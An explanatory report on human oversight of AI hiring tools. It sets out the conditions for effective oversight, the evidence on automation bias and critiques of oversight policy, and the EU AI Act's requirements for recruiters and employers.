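# The conditions for effective human oversight of AI, and whether recruiters meet them

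## What human oversight means when recruiters use AI

Human oversight of AI means that at least one person, called an overseer, supervises an AI system to reduce risk and can influence how the system operates or what effects it has. Laws and company policies rely on overseers to catch the mistakes of systems that help diagnose patients or select job applicants.

In hiring, the person who oversees an AI system is often the recruiter who uses it to choose between applicants. Recruiters are among the best-studied professional users of such systems. Researchers have interviewed them and run field experiments on their decisions, so there is evidence on how oversight works in practice as well as on how it should work.

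### The stages of hiring and the AI in them

In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) divide recruitment into five stages: job design, sourcing, screening, interviewing and offer. Between September and December 2025, they interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States about their use of generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text and other content on request). The interviews are good evidence of what these tools do in hiring, but they can't show how common the tools are because all 22 participants had used them.

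In job design, a hiring manager sets out what the job involves and requires. One director of recruitment said his team uses Gemini, Google's AI model, to transcribe its conversation with the hiring manager and sort it into themes. The team then uses these themes to generate interview questions and scoring guides for interviewers. Another director's software looks for patterns among the people his team has already talked to, builds an "ideal profile" from them, and then suggests a job description and an interview plan. In a 2025 survey that the staffing company Randstad ran with ifo, a German economic research institute, 70% of the firms that used AI in recruiting used it to write job advertisements and 55% used it to place them.

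Sourcing means finding candidates, either by advertising and waiting for applications or by searching for suitable people and approaching them. Recruiters have used ranking software for this for years. *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice* (Li, Lassiter and colleagues, 2021) describes how LinkedIn's search engine for recruiters takes a query, a job posting or the profile of an ideal candidate and returns a ranked list of people. Newer systems can carry out a search in several steps. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) reserves the term "recruiting agent" for a system that keeps track of a case, looks things up with tools and adapts its next step to what it finds. Some agents can also act outside the search, for instance by writing to candidates.

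At the screening stage, a person or a tool compares each application with the job's requirements. The simplest tools extract the contents of a résumé or use a chatbot to ask applicants whether they meet the minimum requirements. Others produce a match score. One recruiter interviewed by Surati and colleagues asks ChatGPT for the percentage match between a résumé and the job description. Some employers add written tasks, or games from which the software infers abilities and traits. The most automated tools are agents that screen alone. A senior recruiter described one that approves about 15% of candidates, whom she then moves on to an interview. Several recruiters said they needed such filters because applicants now use AI too, and send in far more applications for jobs that do not suit them.

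AI can take notes while a person conducts an interview, then summarise the answers for the hiring manager or supply text for the candidate's scorecard. It can also replace the interviewer. The applicant then answers questions on video or by voice, and the software scores the answers or writes a report. In some pipelines this happens before a recruiter has drawn up a shortlist, so the interview is also partly a screening step.

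*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such reports in two field experiments on a recruitment platform. Candidates whom recruiters shortlisted with the help of information from an AI interview passed the final human interview more often than those shortlisted from résumés alone. The difference was 17.5 percentage points in one comparison and 20 in the other, and the final interviewers did not know how a candidate had reached them. The estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 8.5 and 11.8 points respectively, and the larger estimate is statistically compatible with no effect. A drawback for applicants was that 75% of those invited to the AI interview never completed it.

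Recruiters most want to keep the offer stage for people. A hiring manager chooses the candidate, but may also see AI summaries from earlier stages. When SHRM, the American professional body for human resources, surveyed its research panel for *The State of AI in HR 2026*, one respondent wanted AI kept out of final candidate evaluations and salary negotiations, and many others insisted that it should support human judgement without replacing it.

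Most of these tools are decision-support systems, which score, rank, summarise or recommend while a person formally decides. The agent that screens candidates alone fits this description less well. A recruiter formally decides about the candidates it passes, but it is much less clear that anyone decides about the rest.

### How many employers use these tools

Employers use AI more in recruiting than in any other part of human resources, but most do not yet report using it there. In SHRM's December 2025 survey, 27% of HR professionals said their organisations used AI in recruiting, and 39% said their organisations used it somewhere in HR. Of organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. These figures are rough because SHRM did not weight the answers to match the population of employers, and it gives the sample as 1,908 people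 in one place and 1,722 in another.

The level appears somewhat lower in Germany. The Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin surveyed workplaces in 2025 and reported the results in *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt* ("growing use of AI in the world of work"). It found that 18% of the workplaces regularly used AI for human resources and another 7% were piloting it. These figures cover all HR work, so the share for recruiting alone may be smaller.

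Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) publishes no figure for AI use in recruitment, but its broader data show why employer surveys can miss some AI use. In June 2026, about 35% of UK businesses with ten or more employees reported using some form of AI, up from about 12% in late 2023. In a separate survey, 55% of workers said they used AI for work or education. The two questions differ, but one likely reason for the gap is that people use AI tools on their own initiative. An employer's survey answer may not include a recruiter who pastes résumés into a chatbot.

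It is therefore reasonable to guess that a quarter of employers use AI in recruiting, though the true share could be much higher or lower. The share of applicants who encounter it is probably higher, because the biggest employers are the most likely to use it and handle the most applications.

### Using a system and overseeing it

The definition at the start of this section follows *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which treats oversight as supervision by a person who typically has authority to influence the system or its effects. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that oversight has to be deliberate, meaning that an organisation must assign people to it, train them and give them a role in its procedures. On this stricter view, a recruiter who happens to notice an absurd score has done something useful,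 but the employer cannot call that an oversight arrangement.

Gaube and colleagues also separate a task from its oversight, and they use a hiring case to show the difference. Applicants record video answers to interview questions. One part of the software transcribes the answers, and another part, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, gives each transcript a fit score from 0 to 100%. The known weakness is the transcription. Poor sound causes errors, which get worse when the applicant's first language is not English, so a capable person with a cheap microphone can get a low score.

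The hiring manager's task in this case is to use the scores to decide whom to invite to an in-person interview. The same manager also has to oversee the AI by judging, for each applicant, whether the score is fit to use. A warning tool displays the transcription error rate and the sound quality, and the manager checks for accents or dialects that may have caused the software to make errors. If something looks wrong, the manager can ignore the score, assess the applicant independently and report the problem. This oversight can take place within the same minute and on the same screen as the task.

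User and overseer are therefore roles, and one person can hold both. Recruiters often do, because they see each output before it has consequences, know how to assess applicants, and were going to make a decision about the person anyway. Having a second person read every application would also use up much of the time that the software was supposed to save. But when a recruiter holds both roles, the aim of filling a vacancy quickly can conflict with guarding against unfair scores.

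Other people can share the work of oversight. In the same hiring case, a technician monitors the scores of whole groups of applicants over time, and compliance officers judge whether a reported problem amounts to unfairness. Both can stop the scoring software. Sterz and colleagues would exclude general performance monitoring from the definition of oversight, whereas Gaube and colleagues include it. The wider definition is more useful for hiring because some errors do not show in any single case. If the scores of non-native speakers are five points too low on average, a recruiter who reads one application at a time is unlikely to notice.

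Employers do not always decide who has which role in oversight. When Gaube and colleagues wrote out their hiring case in full, they noticed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. In the SHRM survey, HR professionals most often said that legal and compliance departments led AI governance and oversight (37%), but those departments are unlikely to see individual applications. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a checklist for employers and developers under the EU's AI Act, includes questions about whether the developer, the recruiter or someone else is responsible for oversight, and whether oversight takes place after each critical step or only at the end.

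### In the loop and on the loop

That question about timing matters because people can oversee a system more or less closely. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of gender bias in recruiting, distinguishes three arrangements. A human in the loop takes part in every decision the system contributes to. A human on the loop lets the system run, monitors it and steps in when something seems to be going wrong. A human out of the loop neither takes part in the decisions nor monitors the system.

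A recruiter who reads every application alongside its score is "in the loop". A recruiter who lets an agent screen applicants and looks through a sample of its rejections each week is "on the loop". The first recruiter must be able to make a fresh judgement many times a day, while the second must be able to stay attentive through long stretches when nothing happens.

A single label for a whole hiring process can mislead, though. Suppose that 400 people apply for a job, the software ranks them, and the recruiter reads the top 20 applications carefully. There is a human in the loop for those 20, but there may be none for the other 380. If a suitable applicant is ranked 150th, the result is a false rejection, meaning that the system has screened out a good candidate or ranked them too low for anyone to see. The recruiter would not catch this error by reading the top 20 more carefully.

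### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

An overseer who looks at an output can follow it or override it. An override is a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation, whether or not it improves the result. For example, a recruiter overrides the software by inviting a candidate it ranked low or rejecting one it ranked high.

Automation bias is the habit of using a system's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. In the video case, it would mean rejecting the applicant with the cheap microphone because of the score, without playing the recording. Sterz and colleagues point out that this is most likely with systems that usually work well, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere. Recruiters have shown something like this pattern. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* describes earlier research in which experienced recruiters benefited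 from lower-quality AI but performed worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better. Better AI may therefore not lead to better decisions if recruiters stop paying attention, an effect called "falling asleep at the wheel".

Algorithm aversion is the opposite habit, in which people reject a system's advice even when following it would give better results. In the video case, a recruiter would ignore a high score based on a clear recording and an accurate transcript, and turn down a capable applicant on a hunch. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* summarises work by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, who found that recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than recommendations from AI. Trusting people more is not an error in itself, since the human expert may well be right. It becomes aversion when the recruiter rejects good advice because it came from AI.

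Algorithm aversion is a failure of oversight, even though the averse recruiter is exercising independent judgement. Oversight is meant to reduce harm, and an applicant who loses an interview to a recruiter's mistaken override is no better off than one who loses it to a faulty score. Automation bias lets the system's errors through, while algorithm aversion adds human errors to decisions that the system had right. Gaube and colleagues' most demanding standard for oversight covers both problems, because it requires people to intervene on wrong outputs and leave sound ones alone, well enough that person and system together do better than either would separately.

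It is hard to judge a recruiter's oversight from the number of overrides alone. A recruiter who overrides 30% of recommendations may be rescuing good applicants or following a hunch, and one who never overrides may have an excellent system or may have stopped reading. To tell these cases apart, one has to know which recommendations were wrong and whether the recruiter was able to notice and correct them. Sterz and colleagues hold that this ability depends on the overseer's power, knowledge, self-control and intentions.

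## The four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues define an effective overseer by four conditions, each of them necessary and all four together enough: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They base this definition on the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. To do that reliably, an overseer must have an action available that would avert the risk, know about both the risk and the action, be able to carry the action out, and want to do so. Someone who valued accuracy or public trust above risk reduction could define effectiveness differently, though Sterz and colleagues see no obvious conflict between those goals and their definition.

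### What each condition means

An example helps to show why each condition seems necessary. Suppose 60 people apply for a job as a ward nurse, and a recruiter reviews a list ranked by software. One applicant has 12 years of experience but has spent the past three years caring for a parent. The software gives too much weight to recent work and places her 41st, although she is one of the best candidates. A recruiter who meets all four conditions should spot the mistake and move her up.

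Causal power is the ability to establish a "sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world". For an overseer the relevant aspect is the risk, so she must be able to change the system, its output or the effects of that output. Someone who supervises a factory robot may need a stop button. For software that assesses university applications, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the provider. In the nurse's case, the recruiter would lack causal power if the software emailed a rejection to everyone below 20th place as soon as the ranking was ready. She might understand the mistake perfectly but be unable to prevent it.

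An overseer can also seem to have causal power but lack it. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that appear to influence the system but make no relevant difference, such as pressing a broken stop button. The recruiter would have a pseudo-option if she could drag the nurse up to fifth place on her own screen but the hiring manager still saw the original ranking. Holding back every invitation for a day to recheck the list might annoy everybody, but it would be a real option because it would change the outcome.

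Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation in which one has to decide. The overseer needs to know roughly what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she could intervene and what each intervention would do. Sometimes she also needs social or cultural knowledge, such as why a good nurse might leave work for three years. A recruiter can correct the ranking without knowing how the software calculated it. But if her screen shows only names and scores, she has no reason to pick out the person in 41st place, even though she is free to move anyone.

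Self-control means that the overseer can choose any course of action open to her and follow through on it. She has to be in a fit state of mind and able to keep her attention on the task. Severe lack of sleep can take this away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. In the nurse's case, the career history is on the screen and the recruiter has permission to change the ranking, but this is her 300th application of the day and she no longer takes in what she reads, so she has lost some knowledge as well as self-control. Sterz and colleagues accept that the other abilities often depend on self-control, but they keep it separate because a person who is alert and free to choose may still lack power or information.

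An overseer has fitting intentions when her aims suit her role, which means she intends to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other interests, such as those of the system's users. Suppose the recruiter sees the nurse's history and could correct the ranking in seconds, but her manager wants the interviews booked by noon and she would rather not reopen the list. The nurse loses her chance of an interview even though the recruiter meets the other three conditions. Ill will is worse than indifference, as in Sterz and colleagues' example of a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the software whenever it ranks people of colour highly. The more power and knowledge such a person has, the more harm they can do.

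### Degrees of effectiveness and the factors behind them

Effectiveness comes in degrees. A recruiter who corrects eight out of ten wrong rankings is more effective than one who corrects five. When Sterz and colleagues call someone simply "effective", they mean effective enough for the context. They leave open how much is enough, arguing that different systems require different amounts of power and knowledge.

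A competent person knows what to do and is able to do it. The definition already covers both, so competence is not a fifth condition, though it does make the conditions easier to meet. A recruiter with years of experience in hospitals would probably understand the nurse's career break sooner than a newcomer would, but her experience makes no difference if the software has already sent the rejections.

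To make the definition more practical, Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors relating to the system's design, the overseer and the workplace, and note which conditions each one usually helps or harms.

| Condition | Factors that usually help | Factors that usually harm |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Options to intervene, an adaptable system, training, domain expertise | Time pressure |
| Epistemic access | An adaptable and understandable system, interpretable inputs and outputs, preselection of outputs to review, training, domain expertise, conscientiousness, motivation, good job design, independent thinking, accountability | Exhaustion, automation bias, time pressure |
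| Self-control | Training, conscientiousness, motivation, good job design, accountability | Exhaustion, automation bias |
| Fitting intentions | Training, conscientiousness, motivation, good job design, sometimes accountability | Exhaustion, automation bias, role conflicts, sometimes accountability |

Training is the only factor that helps with all four conditions. It can include showing people examples of the system's errors, so that they recognise similar ones later. Accountability can help or hinder oversight. A recruiter who expects to explain her decisions may pay more attention, but if she has to file a report only when she overrides the software, she may let mistakes through to avoid the paperwork. A recruiter who both uses and oversees the software can also face a role conflict, for instance when she can correct unfairness only by inviting people who look less suitable.

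Much of this is informed guesswork. It draws on research in psychology, but Sterz and colleagues say that some of the links depend on the context and others need considerable empirical work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the conditions to the design of overseers' jobs. It plausibly suggests that satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely. It also links causal power to overseers' sense that their contribution is meaningful, which seems wrong, since a recruiter with only pseudo-options could still feel that her work was very meaningful.

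### Responsibility and blame

Sterz and colleagues also define moral responsibility in terms of causal power, epistemic access and self-control, in line with common philosophical accounts. They therefore equate effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

Under this formula, the recruiter is responsible for the nurse's rejection if she saw the mistake, could have corrected it and did not bother. She is not responsible if the software sent the rejection automatically, the screen hid the career break, or she was too exhausted to take it in. An employer who wants to blame her therefore has to show that she had the power, the knowledge and the state of mind to prevent the rejection, and her name on an approval form does not show that. The formula is about morality, and Sterz and colleagues caution against using it as a blueprint for the law.

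The three conditions don't necessarily excuse a recruiter who lacked knowledge because she skipped the training, or was exhausted because she had stayed up all night, since they also apply to her earlier choice. If she could have attended the training, knew why it mattered and freely stayed away, she is responsible for that and arguably for the mistakes that predictably followed. If her employer never offered any training, or gave her 300 applications to review in a day, then by the same reasoning the employer is responsible. More than one party can be responsible, so blaming the employer does not automatically clear the recruiter.

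People who lack the conditions can still take the blame. The researcher M. C. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to a reviewer who approves 300 proposals a day without the authority or information to prevent harm. The book treats such a reviewer's approvals as evidence that the oversight design failed, and argues that accountability under EU data protection law stays with the organisation.

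A person can also be responsible without being to blame. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes blame from answerability, which is the obligation to explain and justify what happened. The paper concerns AI agents that take many small steps without anyone approving each one. It argues that the person who sets up an agent is answerable for the harm it does, even if she was not at fault and could not have controlled the particular step, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. A head of recruitment who lets an agent screen applicants would therefore owe the nurse an explanation even if nobody at the company had ever seen her application. Answerability is a useful addition to the formula, which could otherwise leave rejected applicants with nobody to ask.

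### Whether "sufficient" makes the definition circular

The definitions of causal power and epistemic access both contain the word "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues explain that overseers' knowledge is sufficient when it is enough to achieve their objectives, mainly reducing risk. The definition then comes close to saying that overseers are effective when they have whatever it takes to be effective. This also makes it hard to disprove, because if a recruiter with excellent training and a clear screen still misses the nurse, one can always say that her knowledge was insufficient.

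The definition is still informative because it shows where to look when oversight fails, even though it doesn't specify how much of each condition is enough. It also rules out some arrangements. A well-informed reviewer with no authority, for example, is not an effective overseer, whatever her job title.

However, judging whether a particular recruiter is effective requires a standard that does not mention the conditions. Gaube and colleagues provide one by defining the goal of oversight as sufficiently reducing the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They judge its effectiveness by how far it makes harm less likely and less severe. Evidence could then support or undermine the claim that people who better meet the four conditions, by having more power, knowledge, self-control and suitable aims, will prevent more harm. An employer could decide in advance that recruiters must catch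 eight out of ten wrong rankings, and then measure whether they do.

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts this kind of measurement with checklists. A checklist can confirm that a recruiter attended a course, but not that she learned enough to notice a bad ranking. Measurement takes more expertise, and someone still has to decide whether eight out of ten is good enough. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, face the same problem with their definition, which requires an overseer to be in a position to "substantially" reduce risks. They acknowledge there is no ground truth for what counts as safe enough.

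### When harm falls although a condition is missing

An experiment with a simulated drone seems at first to show that people can prevent harm without causal power. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to watch ten short videos of a delivery drone that ran into problems such as bad weather. For each video, they saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving different groups with six, four, two or one to choose from. It never greyed out the correct action. In the last video, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced a failure.

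Participants who had only one action made better and faster decisions than the other groups in the first nine videos. They also felt less responsible for the crash. Whether participants had two, four or six actions made no significant difference to their accuracy or how responsible they felt. Participants could always reject every action, but this couldn't save the drone, and they did it in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest that the option to reject was a pseudo-choice.

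So harm fell when the overseers had almost no power, but they did not cause the drop. The simulated AI was always right, and the participants only had to click on its answer. If it had greyed out the correct action, they could have done nothing about it. The four conditions are what a person needs to reduce risk reliably, but risk can also fall for other reasons, such as better software or luck. Faas and colleagues do raise the awkward question of why anyone should require human oversight where removing the human's choice gives the best results. This is a weaker objection to oversight in hiring, where no system is always right about who would be good at a job.

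The experiment is better evidence about how people feel than about who is responsible. The participants were online volunteers, no real drone was involved, and the study measured their own judgements. It still suggests a practical problem, because people with no real choice felt less responsible but did not hold the developer more responsible to make up for it.

An overseer with the wrong aims can also reduce harm. A recruiter might move the nurse up the list because they are friends. That helps the nurse, but favoring friends doesn't reliably reduce risk, because the next friend may be unsuitable. A recruiter who corrects mistakes only because an auditor checks her work is a harder case. She is protecting herself, but she does intend to correct the mistakes, and Sterz and colleagues define the condition by what overseers intend rather than by their deeper motives. It seems right to count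 her as effective as long as the audits continue.

### Teams and layers of oversight

The definition applies to individuals. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to be responsible for the same risk if each meets the conditions. They leave out group responsibility for simplicity, but note that one could adapt the definition to include it.

Suppose an analyst notices that applicants with career breaks rank an average of 15 places lower than equally qualified applicants without them. The analyst has no authority over the software, and the head of recruitment, who could suspend it, never sees the figures. Neither can oversee the software effectively alone, but together they can if the analyst reports the pattern, the head of recruitment reads the report before the rejections go out, and both know whose job it is to act. Even if a team's members have all the right qualities between them,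 the team meets the conditions only if the knowledge reaches someone with the power and the will to use it in time.

Gaube and colleagues build this division of labour into a framework with three layers of oversight. Real-time oversight corrects or stops single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight reviews the system's performance over many cases and can lead to retraining, redesign or changes in how people use it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. In the nurse's case, a recruiter could move her up the list, a developer could change how the software treats career breaks, and a compliance officer could insist on that change. Only the recruiter is likely to act in time to help her, but the other two could help many later applicants.

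Layers also help when a recruiter is both user and overseer. Baum and Laux warn that people who take part in a decision process can lose the critical distance that oversight requires. They recommend that someone independent review the system at another layer, and that designers make the software show users where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark. They add that clicking "approve" on every decision doesn't make someone an overseer.

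### From conditions to steps

The four conditions mostly describe what an overseer must have, not the order in which oversight happens. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a repeated cycle in which people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. They compare monitoring to picking out a signal from background noise. Monitoring succeeds only if the right information is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. An intervention succeeds only if the overseer is able to act and the action is feasible in the circumstances.

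Gaube and colleagues connect monitoring with knowledge, and intervention with causal influence and control. Their descriptions of the individual steps suggest a closer match.

| Step | Matching conditions | What it takes in the nurse's case |
|---|---|---|
| Information is available | Epistemic access | The screen shows her full career history |
| The overseer detects it | Epistemic access, self-control | The recruiter notices the career break among 60 applications |
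| The overseer interprets it correctly | Epistemic access | She realises that the software has misjudged the break |
| The overseer is able to act | Causal power, epistemic access, fitting intentions | She has the permission, skill and willingness to change the ranking |
| The intervention is feasible | Causal power | She has time to change it before the rejections go out |

The steps are useful mainly because they separate three ways a recruiter can fail to know something, each with its own remedy. If the career break is not on the screen, the employer needs to change the software. If it is there but easy to miss, a better layout or fewer alerts might help. If the recruiter sees it and draws the wrong conclusion, she probably needs training or feedback on past decisions.

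The steps are less helpful for assigning blame. Gaube and colleagues count willingness as part of being able to act, so a recruiter who could not correct the ranking would fail at the same step as one who was unwilling to, though the responsibility formula treats them very differently. Self-control also has no separate step, so an employer could easily mistake an exhausted recruiter for one who needs a better screen. Employers would benefit from using the steps to find out where oversight failed and the four conditions to find out why.

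### Whether people can do what oversight asks

Some critics doubt that people can meet such conditions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that there is little evidence for any of the three approaches.

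Organisations can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp them. Oversight is more substantial when that person has discretion over the decision, but people often use discretion badly. Police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States, by contrast, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

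The policies that call for "meaningful" input come closest to the four conditions. They suggest that people must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and avoid depending on it. These abilities roughly correspond to causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Green replies that most officials in high-stakes settings already have the authority to disagree, and that this authority hasn't improved outcomes. Explanations of algorithms have not reliably helped people use them and have sometimes made people trust wrong advice more. Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

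More generally, organisations usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Green argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one. If so, oversight will get harder as the systems improve.

Green also objects that oversight policies make bad systems look acceptable and shift blame onto junior staff. After facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, their chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

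Green would replace reliance on human oversight with "institutional oversight", which has two stages. In the first, a government agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide experimental evidence that people can oversee it. The agency should assume that human oversight does not work until someone proves otherwise. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm. Private employers have no obvious equivalent of the public vote, but they could easily adopt the first stage by testing their recruiters before relying on them.

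The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, shares many of these worries. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists 12 mistaken assumptions, most of which amount to taking one of the four conditions for granted.

Two of the four conditions are about causal power. Overseers must have the authority to decide and suitable means of overriding the system. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could officially override it, but they had too much work and too little guidance, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

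Four assumptions concern knowledge: that overseers know what to do, that explanations improve oversight, that systems will face only conditions their designers expected, and that systems will hand unusual cases to a person. The last assumption would be especially dangerous for the nurse, because software that has misjudged her career may not flag her case as unusual. On explanations, the EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose less accurately when they saw wrong recommendations with simple explanations.

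As for self-control, organisations wrongly assume that automation doesn't affect people's judgement and that people are in a fit state to step in. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver, who could have braked, was watching a television show on her phone. The EDPS's restatement of the four conditions misses this kind of failure because it replaces self-control with "agency", which it describes as being able to override the system when appropriate. That is very close to causal power.

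One condition is that overseers have fitting intentions. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff were supposed to review automated debt notices to people on welfare. Many did not review them properly because management targets rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy.

The other three assumptions are about the arrangement as a whole: that a decision is not automated if a human supervises it, that people and machines work better together, and that oversight can make up for a system's faults.

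Sterz and colleagues reply to critics that the evidence on oversight is mixed, and that people have caught errors in some real settings. Green acknowledges one such case, at a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. Design can also help. In one approach, the system presents a set of answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set contains only one answer, the system decides alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This made decisions more accurate for certain tasks. Green also thinks some improvement is possible, for instance by asking people to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's advice, but doubts that training and design can fully solve the problem.

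Part of the disagreement is over what "human oversight" means. Green uses the term only for judgements about specific predictions as the algorithm makes them. The systemic and compliance layers that Gaube and colleagues describe would mostly fall outside this definition, and some of the work done in those layers resembles what Green calls institutional oversight.

Green's evidence is compatible with the four conditions and in one respect supports them. It shows that the authority to override achieves little without the knowledge and self-control to use it well, as one would expect from the definition. The disagreement is about how often organisations can meet all four conditions at once, and who should have to prove that they have. Green has the better argument on the burden of proof, because rejected applicants can rarely tell whether anyone oversaw the software properly. It is therefore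 reasonable to expect the employer that relies on that oversight to provide evidence of it.

The conditions don't address Green's worry about legitimacy. Meeting them shows that a recruiter can correct a system's mistakes, but the employer may still be wrong to use that system. A recruiter might meet all four while supervising software that supposedly infers honesty from applicants' faces, and her diligence could make it harder to persuade the employer to stop using it.

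## What the law requires of the person who oversees

Most laws on AI and personal data require some of the four conditions, though they use different terms. They often require the overseer to have authority to change a decision and knowledge of the system. A few touch on her attention, and almost none deal with her aims.

The laws also differ in when they apply. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk recruitment software no matter how many people take part in the decision. Data protection law in the EU and the UK, and one of California's two sets of rules, impose special duties only when no person is properly involved. Those laws therefore need a test for how much involvement is enough.

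### What the AI Act requires of the software

The AI Act, passed in 2024, places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. As *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* notes, these include systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The Act divides responsibility for meeting the requirements between the provider, which develops the system or supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. In hiring, the deployer is usually the employer.

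Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has the current wording. Article 14(4) lists five things the system must enable overseers to do. The example of the nurse whom the software ranked 41st because of a career break shows what each would mean for a recruiter.

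Point (a) covers understanding the system's capacities and limitations and monitoring it for anomalies, which is epistemic access. The recruiter is more likely to notice the mistake if she knows that the software weights recent work heavily. Article 13 helps by requiring the provider to supply instructions that give the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, "when appropriate", the system's performance for particular groups of people.

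Point (b) is to remain aware of automation bias. It is the closest Article 14 comes to self-control, and it applies particularly to systems that make recommendations to human decision-makers, as most hiring software does. But awareness is a form of knowledge, and a recruiter who knows that people rely too much on scores can still do so herself by her 300th application. Given Green's evidence that training does not eliminate automation bias, point (b) alone probably does little for self-control.

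Point (c), interpreting the output correctly, is also a matter of epistemic access. A match score of 60% might mean that the résumé contains 60% of the listed skills, or that the applicant scored higher than 60% of the others. A recruiter who confuses the two will misjudge applicants even if the software has made no error.

Point (d) concerns causal power. The overseer must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The word "reverse" matters in hiring because software can send rejections before anyone has looked at them. The recruiter would then need a way to bring the nurse back into the process.

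Point (e) covers the ability to intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely, which is causal power over the whole system. If the recruiter found ten misjudged career breaks in one morning, she would want to halt the ranking as well as correct those errors.

Article 14 therefore covers power and knowledge fairly well, but the provider has to enable them only "as appropriate and proportionate", and enabling oversight does not guarantee that it happens. A provider could sell software with clear explanations and a working override to an employer whose recruiters have no time to use either. The Act has a stricter rule that applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, but not to recruitment. It normally requires two competent, trained people with the necessary authority to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

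Sterz and colleagues used the Act to test their definition of effective oversight, and they argue that it is more general than the Act and more useful in practice. It is also more complete, since it covers the overseer's state of mind and aims.

### What the AI Act requires of the employer

Article 26(2) requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Competence and training correspond to epistemic access, and authority corresponds to causal power.

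"Support" is harder to match to a condition for effective oversight because the Act does not define it. A generous reading would include enough time, a manageable number of applications and managers who accept overrides, all of which would help with self-control and probably with intentions, while a narrow one could include only a manual and a helpdesk. The Act's "necessary" is also as vague as "sufficient" in Sterz and colleagues' definition.

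Other parts of Article 26 make oversight easier to carry out and to check. Employers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and tell applicants that they are using it. They must keep any system logs they control for at least six months, and these could help show how often recruiters changed the system's recommendations. An employer that has reason to think the system poses a risk, as the Act defines it, must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Breaches of Article 26 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms.

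The Act also requires some deployers to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it, and to describe their oversight arrangements in the assessment. These deployers are public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and certain lenders and insurers. Most private employers do not have to do the assessment.

Under Article 25, an employer can also become a provider without meaning to, if it changes the intended purpose of an AI system, including a general-purpose one, in a way that makes the system high-risk. An employer that sets up ChatGPT to score résumés has arguably done that. It would then have to meet Article 14 itself, although it did not build the system and can't see how it works.

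*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (November 2026) turns Articles 9 to 15 of the Act into questions that the provider of a recruitment system can use to collect evidence of compliance. The researchers developed the questions with the compliance and software teams of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They chose the difficult case of a system built on another company's language model, which reads the résumés, scores the applicants and helps produce the shortlist.

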